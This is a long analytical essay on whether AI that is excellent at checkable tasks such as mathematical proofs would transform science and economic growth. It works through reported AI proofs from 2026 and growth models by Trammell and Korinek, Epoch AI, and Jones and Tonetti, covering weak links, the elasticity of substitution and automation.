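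Many experts had been sure that the exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in this over the decades. Aaronson had doubted it, but never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than one of the hardest problems in computer science. The October release also contained a positive answer to a question about quantum computers that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007, though most specialists had expected a negative one. If OpenAI had trained its model only to satisfy expert raters, the raters would have had reason to mark both answers as probably wrong, but the answers had proofs, which are valid regardless of what experts expect.

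OpenAI's model also found faster algorithms for basic tasks. One efficiently estimates how many ways there are to pair up all the points of a network along its links. Others multiply long whole numbers, or split a signal into its frequencies, in fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the input. That barrier had stood since the 1960s. The new methods only just pass it, taking n times (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps according to Aaronson, who gives the number of nines as approximate. The gain is far too small to speed up any real program, but it shows that n log n is not the minimum number of steps these tasks require.

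On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day the volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics had certified it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report confirming four things: the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

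People did more of the work on this proof than on most of OpenAI's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so the Lean community could establish that it was correct long before anyone understood it.

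Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that since the late 1970s researchers had regarded this problem as a warm-up for the question of whether P equals NP. The two proofs give different lower bounds on how hard a certain calculation is. Because two companies reached the same goal on the same day, it is harder to attribute these results to one lucky run or one unusually gifted user.

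djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that the headline news in mid-2025 was that AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By December 2026 djbinder considered AI superhuman at solving open problems, a change without precedent in the history of science.

A fast computer can sometimes disprove a conjecture by trying many cases until it finds a counterexample. That would explain only a small part of OpenAI's October release, where Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 percent. Most of the results were general proofs, which a computer could not have produced just by trying cases.

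### Obedient students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, makes a different argument for a ceiling, which would apply even if AI became excellent at answering questions. In the 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf argues that great scientists succeed by asking questions that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask. Wolf draws on personal experience, having earned top marks throughout school and then become what the essay calls a mediocre researcher, unable to invent anything that was not already in a book except for useless variations.

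Wolf expected AI to have the same weakness if developers continued as they were, and predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's country of geniuses. He said language models fill in gaps between things people already know. He also argued that tests with fixed answers, such as exams written by specialists, reward the talents of a good student but would miss those of someone like Copernicus. He suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that was not in its training data, to see whether it would begin to ask the right questions.

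AI proofs of famous conjectures, such as the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, do not by themselves refute this view, because people had posed the conjectures long before AI proved them. Wolf expected AI to produce at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, but would not have counted it as a paradigm shift. Wolf argued that even a brilliant move in the board game Go is a student's answer to a question set by the rules, and that inventing Go would be closer to what Einstein did.

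Wolf also claimed that language models had not created new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. By October 2026 this was no longer true. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's release, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used the trick and two papers that build on it to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". The model did what Wolf thought obedient students could not do, although the trick itself came from people.

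CRISPR, one of Wolf's examples, also looks closer to what AI can do than the essay suggests. Biologists already knew it as part of a bacterial immune system when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. That was a new use for a known mechanism, much like the medical use of the Hubble algorithms. Special relativity is a better example for Wolf, because it required Einstein to give up an assumption about time that nearly everyone shared.

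Asking questions may become more important as AI answers them faster. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that people were using up the supply of fruitful open problems. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but solving most of them would teach nobody anything. If AI cannot learn to tell a fruitful question from a pointless one, people will still do an essential part of research, even in mathematics. No automatic checker can score that skill quickly, because a question's value may become clear only years later, when others have built on the answer.

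### Tasks with little room for improvement

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that some tasks limit how well AI can perform, regardless of how it is trained. These tasks have a large irreducible error, which remains however well someone does them because the outcome depends partly on chance. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the best possible forecaster will call it correctly 70 percent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting political events and in persuading others to act against their own interests, so they predicted that AI would not do much better at either. In chess, by contrast, people were far from the limit, and computers became much better than them.

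This argument only weakly supports the assistant scenario. Where it holds, AI ends up level with the best people, so it gives no reason to expect AI to stay below them. The limit also depends on what information is available. A doctor may be unable to tell from a patient's symptoms whether a drug will work, but a genetic test might reveal it. Discovering such a test is a research problem, and the argument has no bearing on who will solve it. The argument also has little relevance to proofs or algorithm design, where chance plays no part in whether an answer is right.

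### Fields without a quick check

The need for new data is therefore the strongest part of the case for a ceiling. In mathematics and programming, an AI can find out in seconds or minutes whether an attempt worked. TTT-Discover's 25,600 attempts cost about two cents each. If each had instead required a laboratory experiment that cost $1,000 and took a month, the search would have cost $25.6 million and lasted more than four years, even if the laboratory could run all 512 experiments in a round at once. The same AI using the same method would be almost useless in a field that depended on such experiments, even though it could make discoveries in mathematics or programming.

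A computer model of the experiment could replace most of the real experiments, but only if it is very reliable. Suppose one of the 25,600 candidates is really good, and the model wrongly rates one bad candidate in 1,000 as good. Researchers would then have to test about 26 bad candidates along with the good one, which is still far fewer than 25,600. Errors are more dangerous when an AI learns from the model's scores, because training then favours candidates that the model wrongly scores highly as well as those that are really good.

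Some problems in biology are easier for AI than others. AlphaFold could surpass people at predicting protein shapes because it learned from shapes that biologists had measured over decades of laboratory work, not from their opinions. TTT-Discover's one result in biology was a better program for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. The program scored 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the best human method, and it helps biologists get more out of data they already have. This is evidence of AI-led discovery in data analysis more than in experimental biology, because the AI ran no experiments and did not discover how any cell works.

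Chemistry poses a similar difficulty. A computer can score a proposed molecule by its predicted properties, but someone still has to make it and find out whether it is stable, safe and useful. The more closely the predictions match laboratory results, the more drug discovery AI can do without waiting for experiments.

In software security, discoveries are often quick to check, but many add knowledge that matters little. An AI that suspects a flaw in a program can often test it by trying to break in. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, found that most of the additional flaws disclosed that year in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software, carried a mark showing that AI had helped. For Microsoft's products and the Firefox browser, AI received credit for only a small share of the increase. Disclosures generally rose less for severe flaws than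 for minor ones, and the number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit rose much less than the total.

Social science is harder still. To find out whether a school reform raises people's earnings, researchers may have to wait twenty years, and they cannot put the same generation through school again without it. They may also disagree about whether earnings are the right measure. An AI can search existing records for evidence, but if they do not settle the question, somebody has to judge which explanation is most convincing. The original argument about human raters then applies, because training would reward explanations that experts find persuasive, whether or not they are true.

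Human judgement is a better guide where the goal is to produce a reaction in people than where the goal is to find the truth. A theory of inflation can persuade every economist and still be wrong. For films, Cunningham suggests that a sufficiently good model of human preferences could lead to excellent work. Viewers can recognise a film as better than any they have seen without being able to make it, so an AI could surpass every director with people as its only judges.

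The partial version of the scenario is therefore the most plausible, with AI extending knowledge on questions that a computer can check easily but not on those that need experiments, fieldwork or contested judgement. This differs from the usual picture, in which the assistant lacks genius. The model that produced OpenAI's October results worked across most of mathematics. If its skill carries over to biology, AI could produce more good hypotheses than laboratories could test, and the scarce human contribution would be running experiments rather than having ideas. If it does not, biologists would still have to supply the ideas as well.

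## Growth from automating work without new ideas

In fields where AI cannot make discoveries, it can raise output only by doing existing work more cheaply or by spreading existing methods. Cheaper work could raise output a great deal, because machines that replace workers can also build more machines. Spreading existing methods can bring other firms up to the level of the best firms, but no further.

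### Machines that build machines

More equipment normally brings diminishing returns. A bakery with two bakers and ten ovens gains little from an eleventh, because nobody is free to use it. In most economic models, growth in output per worker therefore eventually stops unless new technology keeps making workers more productive.

This changes if machines can replace the bakers too. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in September 2025, work out what follows. (They call AI transformative if it lets capital replace labour closely enough to drive growth by itself, which is narrower than the usual comparison with the Industrial Revolution.) In the simplest case, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, and output is

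AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what a unit of each produces in a year. People save a share s of output and turn it into new machines, while a share d of the existing machines wears out. The stock of machines therefore changes by s(AK + BL) − dK a year, and dividing by K gives its growth rate:

sA − d + sBL/K

As machines come to outnumber workers, the last term shrinks towards zero and growth settles at sA − d. With A at 0.5, a saving rate (s) of 30 percent and 5 percent of machines wearing out each year (d), the economy ends up growing by 10 percent a year. Output then doubles about every seven years without any new ideas or improvements to the machines.

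The result depends heavily on the values assumed. With A at 0.5, a machine worth $100 produces $50 of output a year, whereas Korinek and colleagues assume that capital today earns about $11.50 a year on every $100, before wear and tear. Growth can continue without new ideas only if A exceeds d/s, which is one-sixth in this example. Machines that could do any job but produced only $15 a year per $100 would make the economy richer once, and then growth would stop.

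Growth depends just as much on saving. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, the United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital, or roughly 17 percent of its output. At that rate, the same machines would produce growth of only 3.6 percent. People might save more if machines earned such high returns, and income would also shift from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more. But Trammell and Korinek point out that higher interest rates can also lower saving.

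In many versions of the theory, an AI that did all the research and left every other job to people would raise long-run growth less than machines that do ordinary work. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how much research it takes to keep technology improving. On that estimate, automating research alone would raise long-run growth in output per person from a third of the population's growth rate to a half, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year if the population grew by 1 percent a year. Growth could be much faster for a while on the way, and it could become explosive if research everywhere paid off as well as it has in computer chips, but automating ordinary work is the more dependable source of fast growth in these models.

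### Running out of land

Machines need space, energy and minerals, and people cannot make more land. Suppose that output is

A × K^0.95 × W^0.05

where W is the fixed supply of land, and landowners always receive 5 percent of income. Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources below 5 percent. Each 1 percent increase in machines now adds slightly less than 1 percent to output, so growth gradually slows. It ends when saving only just replaces the machines that wear out. With W set to 1, this happens when

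K = (sA/d)^(1/0.05)

In the example sA/d is 3, so an economy that starts with one unit of capital ends with 3 to the 20th power, or about 3.5 billion. Growth has a limit, but it is unrealistically high. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, if energy use rose in step with output, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface after increasing somewhat more than 5,000 times.

The huge number comes from the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between machines and land is exactly one. More machines can then always make up for scarce land, and land's share of income never rises. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting point, output is instead

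A / (0.95/K + 0.05/W)

and growth ends when capital is only 41 times its starting level. By then landowners receive more than two-thirds of income. So a change in one parameter, which economists cannot measure for an economy full of self-building machines, reduces the limit from 3.5 billion to 41.

The land constraint makes much less difference in the first few decades. After ten years, capital has grown about 2.6-fold without the constraint and 2.5-fold with either version of it. After thirty years, it has grown 17-fold without the constraint, 14-fold with an elasticity of one and 10-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. After ten years of such growth, a government could not tell from the growth rate which limit the economy was heading for.

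Trammell and Korinek use an elasticity of one for most of their analysis because they consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. They also cite evidence that energy is hard to replace in the short run but easier over longer periods. They take this to suggest that the resource share has stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to use resources better. If so, using an elasticity of one already assumes some new ideas, and the lower limit is a better guide to an economy that has none.

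Human researchers still produce some new ideas in the assistant scenario. In the model with an elasticity of one, their discoveries would have a much larger effect on growth than they do now. If land receives 5 percent of income and machines do all the work, long-run growth is TFP growth divided by 0.05. TFP growth of 1 percent a year, close to the recent American rate, would support output growth of 20 percent a year. In the example, growth would start at about 10 percent and rise very slowly towards 20. When capital receives only a third of income and people remain essential, the same discoveries support growth of about 1.5 percent a year in output per worker.

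### Assistants without hands

This kind of growth requires machines that can replace physical labour as well as office work. An assistant that works only on a screen can design a factory, order the parts and manage the accounts, but it cannot pour the concrete or repair a conveyor belt. Every new data centre for running more assistants would need builders and electricians, so the number of assistants could not keep growing without human labour, however skilled they became at office work.

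Physical labour would then limit growth as land does in the example, but much sooner. Korinek and colleagues classify 62.4 percent of American workers as cognitive and assume that labour receives 60 percent of income. If machines replaced all the cognitive workers, the others would still account for about 22.6 percent of income. This probably understates the share of physical work, because the cognitive group includes doctors and nurses. The table applies the same formulas to different fixed inputs, one at a time, using the earlier example's saving rate, wear and machine output.

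| What machines cannot replace | Starting share of income | Final capital, elasticity of 1 | Final capital, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labour | 60% | 6 times the start | 4 times |
| Physical labour | 22.6% | about 130 times | 10 times |
| Land | 5% | 3.5 billion times | 41 times |

Automating all office work would raise the limit on capital a lot if other inputs could easily replace scarce physical labour. If they could not, the limit would rise only from 4 times the starting capital to 10 times, because physical jobs would become weak links, essential tasks that hold back everything else.

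Growth can last even if machines replace people in only part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can make more machines without human labour, while people still work in shops, restaurants and hospitals. If consumer goods and services depend 40 percent on capital and 60 percent on labour, with an elasticity of substitution of one, consumption grows at 40 percent of the rate of capital. In the example, capital grows 10 percent a year, so consumption would grow 4 percent a year. But machines would have to run the mines, factories and construction sites that produce machines, which screen-based assistants cannot do.

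Robots might follow without any further breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek argue that if people know how to build a machine that can do every job, even at an exorbitant price, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. But in their model, wages keep rising because technology keeps improving. If technology stood still, capital per worker would level off, and wages might stop rising before the machine was worth building. Whether self-sustaining growth begins could therefore depend on human researchers, even if that growth needed no new ideas afterwards.

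Screen-based AI could still bring a large one-time gain. In the "extreme" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs 30 percent of all tasks in the American economy by 2030, with no advance in robotics. GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI and growing by 15.4 percent a year, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher. Almost all the extra output comes from doing known tasks more cheaply and adding capital.

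This is close to the assistant scenario, but new ideas about AI itself are hidden in the assumptions. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI cuts the cost of each task it performs by far more in 2030 than in 2026. They approximate the effect on TFP as

labour's share × share of tasks done by AI × gain per task

The gain per task, measured in logarithms, rises from 0.45 to 0.8 in the extreme scenario. By the formula, TFP rises about 14 percent by 2030 (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8). If the gain stayed at 0.45, equally widespread AI would raise TFP by only about 8 percent.

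There was little sign of either kind of growth when Trammell and Korinek revised their review. Capital and labour were still complements, growth was not accelerating, and the supply chains for robots and computers showed little evidence of machines driving their own expansion. Later American data look similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly accounts of business productivity, *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), put growth in output per hour at 2.2 percent in 2025, close to the 2 percent average since 1987. TFP grew by 0.8 percent, slightly below its average.

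### How much growth comes from research

Epoch AI's 2025 article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research and development (R&D) contributes much less to growth than people think. It responds to AI company leaders such as Amodei and Hassabis, who expect many of AI's benefits to come through science. If most growth did come from research, assistants that could not do it would miss most of AI's potential value.

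American output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Total factor productivity (TFP) contributed about 0.8 percentage points of that growth, including about 0.2 points from private R&D. Epoch AI adds another 0.2 points for government research, so R&D accounts for about half of TFP growth and a fifth of productivity growth. Capital deepening contributed about half of productivity growth. Much of the rest, on this view, came from better management, experience and the spread of known methods.

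Epoch AI concludes that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary labour. A 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, probably around five times as much as a 1 percent increase in R&D. A much larger economy could also support more investment and more learning from experience, so growth might reach ten times today's rate or more.

The 0.2 points for private R&D leave out part of its effect. In its *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012), the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that its estimate covers only spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to others. If a drug company earns money from its own discovery, the accounts include that return elsewhere. In the latest accounts, R&D adds another 0.1 points through capital deepening. The spillover estimate also assumes a return of 30 percent a year. If the true return were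 60 percent, the contribution would be 0.4 points.

The estimate of the government's share has changed too. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) studies how productivity responded to changes in the research budgets of five American federal agencies. Its first version credited government research with about a quarter of TFP growth since the Second World War, the figure that Epoch AI used. A December 2025 revision lowers this to a fifth, but still finds returns of 140 to 210 percent on nondefence research, far above the 10 percent that the Bureau's 2012 note assumes for public R&D.

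Adding the direct returns and using the revised figure for government brings the total to about 0.5 points (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.18). That is a quarter of productivity growth since 1987 rather than a fifth, so most of Epoch AI's argument still holds after these corrections.

A more serious problem is that much capital deepening depends on earlier research. When scientists invent a better machine and firms buy it, growth accounts credit the purchase to investment. The Bureau warns in its note that such accounts record only the immediate cause of growth. In a standard growth model with a labour share of 60 percent, each point of TFP growth eventually raises growth in output per worker by about 1.67 points, because better technology makes more equipment worth buying. By that ratio, Epoch AI's 0.4 points would account for about 0.67 points, or a third, of productivity growth.

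While people remain essential, investment depends on new ideas from research to stay worthwhile. If machines could replace people completely, as in Trammell and Korinek's example, investment could continue without new ideas. Epoch AI's case is therefore strongest for AI that can do physical work and weaker for assistants that work only on a screen.

Epoch AI also considers the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, which attribute all TFP growth to research. Even then, 1 percent more R&D would raise output by about 0.3 percent in the long run, half the effect of 1 percent more labour. But according to Epoch AI, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Adding 1 percent to all labour therefore costs 20 times as much as adding 1 percent to R&D labour, for twice the gain. Per dollar, extra R&D labour would add about ten times as much output as extra ordinary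 labour, or about four times as much using Epoch AI's own lower estimate of the effect of R&D. These ratios are somewhat too high, because researchers also need laboratories and equipment.

Automating all labour can be worth more in total than automating research alone, even though the first AI researchers would each be worth more than the first AI office workers. The researchers' advantage would shrink as more AI went into research, and much of the benefit of their work would arrive late and go to other firms. An AI company might reasonably sell office assistants first because it could keep more of the profit. For society, AI's inability to do research would be a larger loss than the small share of people employed in research suggests.

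### Learning by doing

Some of the growth that Epoch AI attributes to causes other than R&D also comes from new knowledge. A shipyard may build its tenth ship faster than its first because its workers have discovered a better order for the welding, one that nobody knew before. The yard has no research department, and its accounts record no R&D.

Even under the strict version of the scenario, assistants could copy the method but not discover it. Under the looser versions, they might make many such small improvements while leaving major discoveries to people. TFP growth includes gains from both copying and discovery, so the half that Epoch AI does not credit to R&D cannot all count as growth without new ideas.

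Experience may also matter for AI itself. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further advances may require data on what people learn at work, much of which nobody writes down. Assistants in ordinary jobs could help collect it. If one assistant found a faster way to process an insurance claim and its developer trained the others on the result, the improvement would spread at once. Growth from experience would then depend on whether developers could use what their customers' assistants had learned, which many firms would want to keep private.

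### Whether ordinary jobs went first

Epoch AI predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research, partly because researchers need many practical skills besides reasoning. It expected science and technology to speed up greatly only after that. The assistant scenario would then be a stage on the way to AI that can do everything.

AI solved famous open problems in mathematics before it had changed most ordinary jobs, the reverse of the order Epoch AI expected. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI had significant use in about 14 percent of the economy's work, measured by pay, and handled about a tenth of the individual cases within that work. By this estimate, AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work. They call the 14 percent conservative, but even several times as much would fall far short of the waves of automation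 that Epoch AI expected before any explosive progress in science.

The forecast was right that a researcher's whole job is hard to automate. AI had not replaced biologists who run laboratories, and people still chose most of the mathematical problems. The mistake was to assume that science would speed up only once AI could do nearly everything a scientist does. Mathematicians also teach, apply for grants and advise students, but AI needed none of those skills to produce proofs. This assumption could still prove correct in fields that need experiments.

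Epoch AI's claim about economic value has held up better. An AI that processes invoices adds to output as soon as a firm uses it well, while a proof of a famous conjecture may change a branch of mathematics and add almost nothing to GDP for years.

### Spreading the best methods

Assistants can also raise output by teaching people and firms to use methods that others already know. But Cunningham sketches a simple model in which this has no effect on total output. Each person knows some recipes for making the same product, and some recipes need less labour than others. Whoever knows the best recipe can hire everyone else to use it.

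Suppose that 100 people bake bread. One of them knows a recipe that yields two loaves per day of work, and the next best recipe yields one. The best baker hires the other 99 people and pays each of them one loaf a day, because that is what the second-best recipe would earn them. Together they make 200 loaves, and the best baker keeps a profit of 99 after setting aside two loaves for their own day's work. The general formulas are

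output = L/c₁

profit = (1/c₁ − 1/c₂) × (L − 1)

where L is the number of people and c₁ and c₂ are the labour costs per loaf of the best and second-best recipes.

If an assistant now teaches everyone the best recipe, output stays at 200 loaves. The profit disappears, and each person receives two loaves a day. To raise output, someone has to invent a better recipe. A recipe that yielded three loaves per person a day would raise the total to 300, no matter who received the gain.

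The zero gain follows from assuming that the best baker can hire everyone at no extra cost, so the best method is already in use everywhere before the assistant arrives. If people could use only the recipes they knew themselves, the 100 people would bake 101 loaves at first, and teaching them all the best recipe would nearly double output, to 200. Cunningham calls knowledge that applies only to a person's own work "embodied", and thinks that AI which shares knowledge mostly affects this kind, as when a chatbot helps someone understand a medical test. This distinction suggests that the zero gain is a special case.

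Real industries look more like the second case. Firms that make similar products often differ widely in how much they produce with the same labour and equipment, and the less productive ones can survive for years. If the best firm could take over the whole market as easily as the best baker, these gaps would quickly disappear. Epoch AI makes the related argument that R&D cannot explain most of TFP, which differs between places for many other reasons.

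The gaps show how much firms could improve, but assistants may not be able to close them. A firm may lag because its managers do not know a better method, or because it has old machines, unreliable suppliers or a market too small for large-scale production. Assistants can help most directly by teaching managers better methods, though the best firms may keep theirs secret.

The studies that Trammell and Korinek list mostly compare people rather than firms. AI narrowed productivity differences among workers in coding, customer service, writing, product design, advertising and legal analysis. It widened them in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries. The study of entrepreneurs comes closest to comparing businesses, and it suggests that advice available to everyone can still help some firms more than others. A customer service worker can often use a suggested reply unchanged,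 but a business owner has to judge which advice suits the business and find the money to act on it.

When assistants help less productive firms catch up by copying better methods, the gain can be large but is limited. If half the firms in an industry produce twice as much as the other half from the same inputs, closing half the gap would raise the industry's output by about 17 percent. Closing all of it would raise output by a third, and copying could then add nothing more until someone found a better method.

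Some of the benefit would not appear in GDP. Cunningham notes that people can use AI to solve problems themselves instead of paying for expert help. If someone drafts a simple contract with an AI assistant instead of paying a lawyer, measured output may fall even though nobody gets worse service. The same assistant in a law firm could raise measured output by letting the lawyers take on more clients.

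## How the tasks left to people limit the gain

Assistants that work only on a screen would leave many tasks to people, and those tasks could hold back the whole economy. How much they do so depends on the share of income that goes to the tasks AI takes over and on how easily firms and households can substitute those tasks for others. Economists can measure the income share fairly well, but they disagree about the ease of substitution, and small changes in it turn a modest gain into an enormous one.

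### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of its booster rockets, turned brittle in the cold and leaked. The accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's theory that a single bad part can ruin a complicated product. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies the same idea to AI in a summary of work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive.

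The standard formula for total output combines the output of each task as follows:

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, the α's are weights for their importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

Suppose that a publisher's output depends equally on writing and editing, and that writing, editing and output all start at 1. If AI makes writing ten times as plentiful, output rises to about 1.8. If writing becomes a million times as plentiful, output rises to just under 2. The publisher can go beyond that only by editing more. The tasks that remain scarce limit output in this way whenever σ is below one, but not when σ is one or more.

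### When part of the work becomes free

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate the gain in an extreme case, where machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. Let s be the share of income that these tasks earn beforehand. In the formula for output, s is also their share of the sum inside the brackets. When their quantity becomes infinite and σ is below one, their part of the sum falls to zero, because (σ−1)/σ is negative. The sum shrinks to (1 − s) times its old value, and raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the change in output:

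new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by about 2 percent. Doing the same for tasks that had earned 30 percent of income would raise output by 43 percent. With σ at 0.8, making those tasks free would multiply output by about four. The table gives output after the change as a multiple of output before it.

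| Income share of the free tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |

The choice of σ therefore matters at least as much as the amount of work AI can do. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, taken to be half of all inputs. GDP would rise by only 19 percent if σ were 0.2, but would double if σ were 0.5.

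The formula assumes that people whose tasks become free stop working. Suppose that office workers, other workers and machines each receive a third of income, roughly the split Jones and Tonetti use. With σ at 0.3, making office work free raises output by 19 percent if the office workers stay idle. If they all move into the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs doubles and output rises by 48 percent instead. With σ at 0.5, the move raises the gain from 50 percent to 100 percent. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a large part of the benefit of automating office work therefore comes from having more builders, nurses and electricians. That part would arrive slowly, because it takes years to train an electrician.

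### How easily tasks replace one another

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. It can't be observed directly, so they start from estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. When wages rise, firms rely more on tasks that machines already do, and they also automate more tasks. These estimates include both responses, so σ should be lower. The capital–labour elasticity averages 0.3 in one review of many studies, while two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

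Korinek and colleagues take their value of 0.5 from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers, so the difference between their values does not come from rival schools of economics. Using 0.5 instead of the other paper's value would raise the gain from making 30 percent of the economy free from 17 percent to 43 percent.

Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, businesses would have shifted their spending towards computing as it became cheaper. The decline suggests that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one.

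Computing's share of income has fallen by less than a third since its peak. This decline does not show that σ is as low as 0.3. At that value, a tenfold rise in computing relative to output would cut the share by a factor of more than 200 if people used computing only for the same tasks as before. Either people kept finding new tasks for computers, as Jones and Tonetti believe, or computing replaces other inputs more easily than they assume.

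The elasticity may also rise with time. A firm whose lawyers cannot read contracts any faster might eventually write simpler ones. Estimates based on what firms did within a few years of a price change could then overstate how much the tasks left to people would limit the gain over several decades.

### Why past automation raised productivity

Jones and Tonetti also use weak links to explain past growth. In their model, firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so the switch itself saves nothing. The saving comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If the machine improves 3.6 percent a year faster, then after ten years the task costs about 30 percent less than it would have with a worker. For the whole economy, this gives

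TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

where the baseline covers the improvement of people and all other sources of productivity. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital received 35 percent of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people and that the baseline was at most −0.1 percent. Nearly all TFP growth therefore came from the faster improvement of machines.

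They then ask what would have happened if firms had used better machines every year, but only for the tasks already automated in 1950. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but those tasks would have earned a shrinking share of income, so capital's share would have been close to zero by 2023 instead of 42 percent.

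The 87 percent figure depends on an unusual measure of how much work firms had automated. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share was about a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. With these estimates and a σ of 0.1, the lost growth falls to 57 percent. With a σ of 0.5, it rises to 134 percent, which would mean that productivity had fallen.

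The result is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. If automation proceeded at half the estimated speed, machines would only have had to improve 0.1 points a year faster than people. Freezing automation might then have reduced TFP growth by as little as 3 percent. The estimate had also changed quickly. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, reports that they attributed about half of past growth to automation. Their qualitative point is more secure, because better looms alone could not have raised living standards for seventy years.

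The assumption that switching a task from people to AI saves nothing may be wrong for assistants. If an AI can draft a contract for a tenth of a lawyer's fee, the firm saves 90 percent at once. But any further saving requires the AI to become cheaper or better, and if AI cannot do the research for that, the pace of improvement depends on human researchers.

### Two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines more productive, which leads firms to automate more tasks. Output rises, and a fixed share of it pays for more research. They call this loop a flywheel, and the tasks that still need people slow it down.

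In one simulation, machines everywhere keep improving at the average pace of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 income per person is 13 percent higher than if the growth rate had stayed constant. For the next 75 years or so, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do all tasks or 3 percent of tasks will always need people.

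In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result means that growth speeds up until the model breaks down. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the real rate, so it does not describe the economy of 2026.

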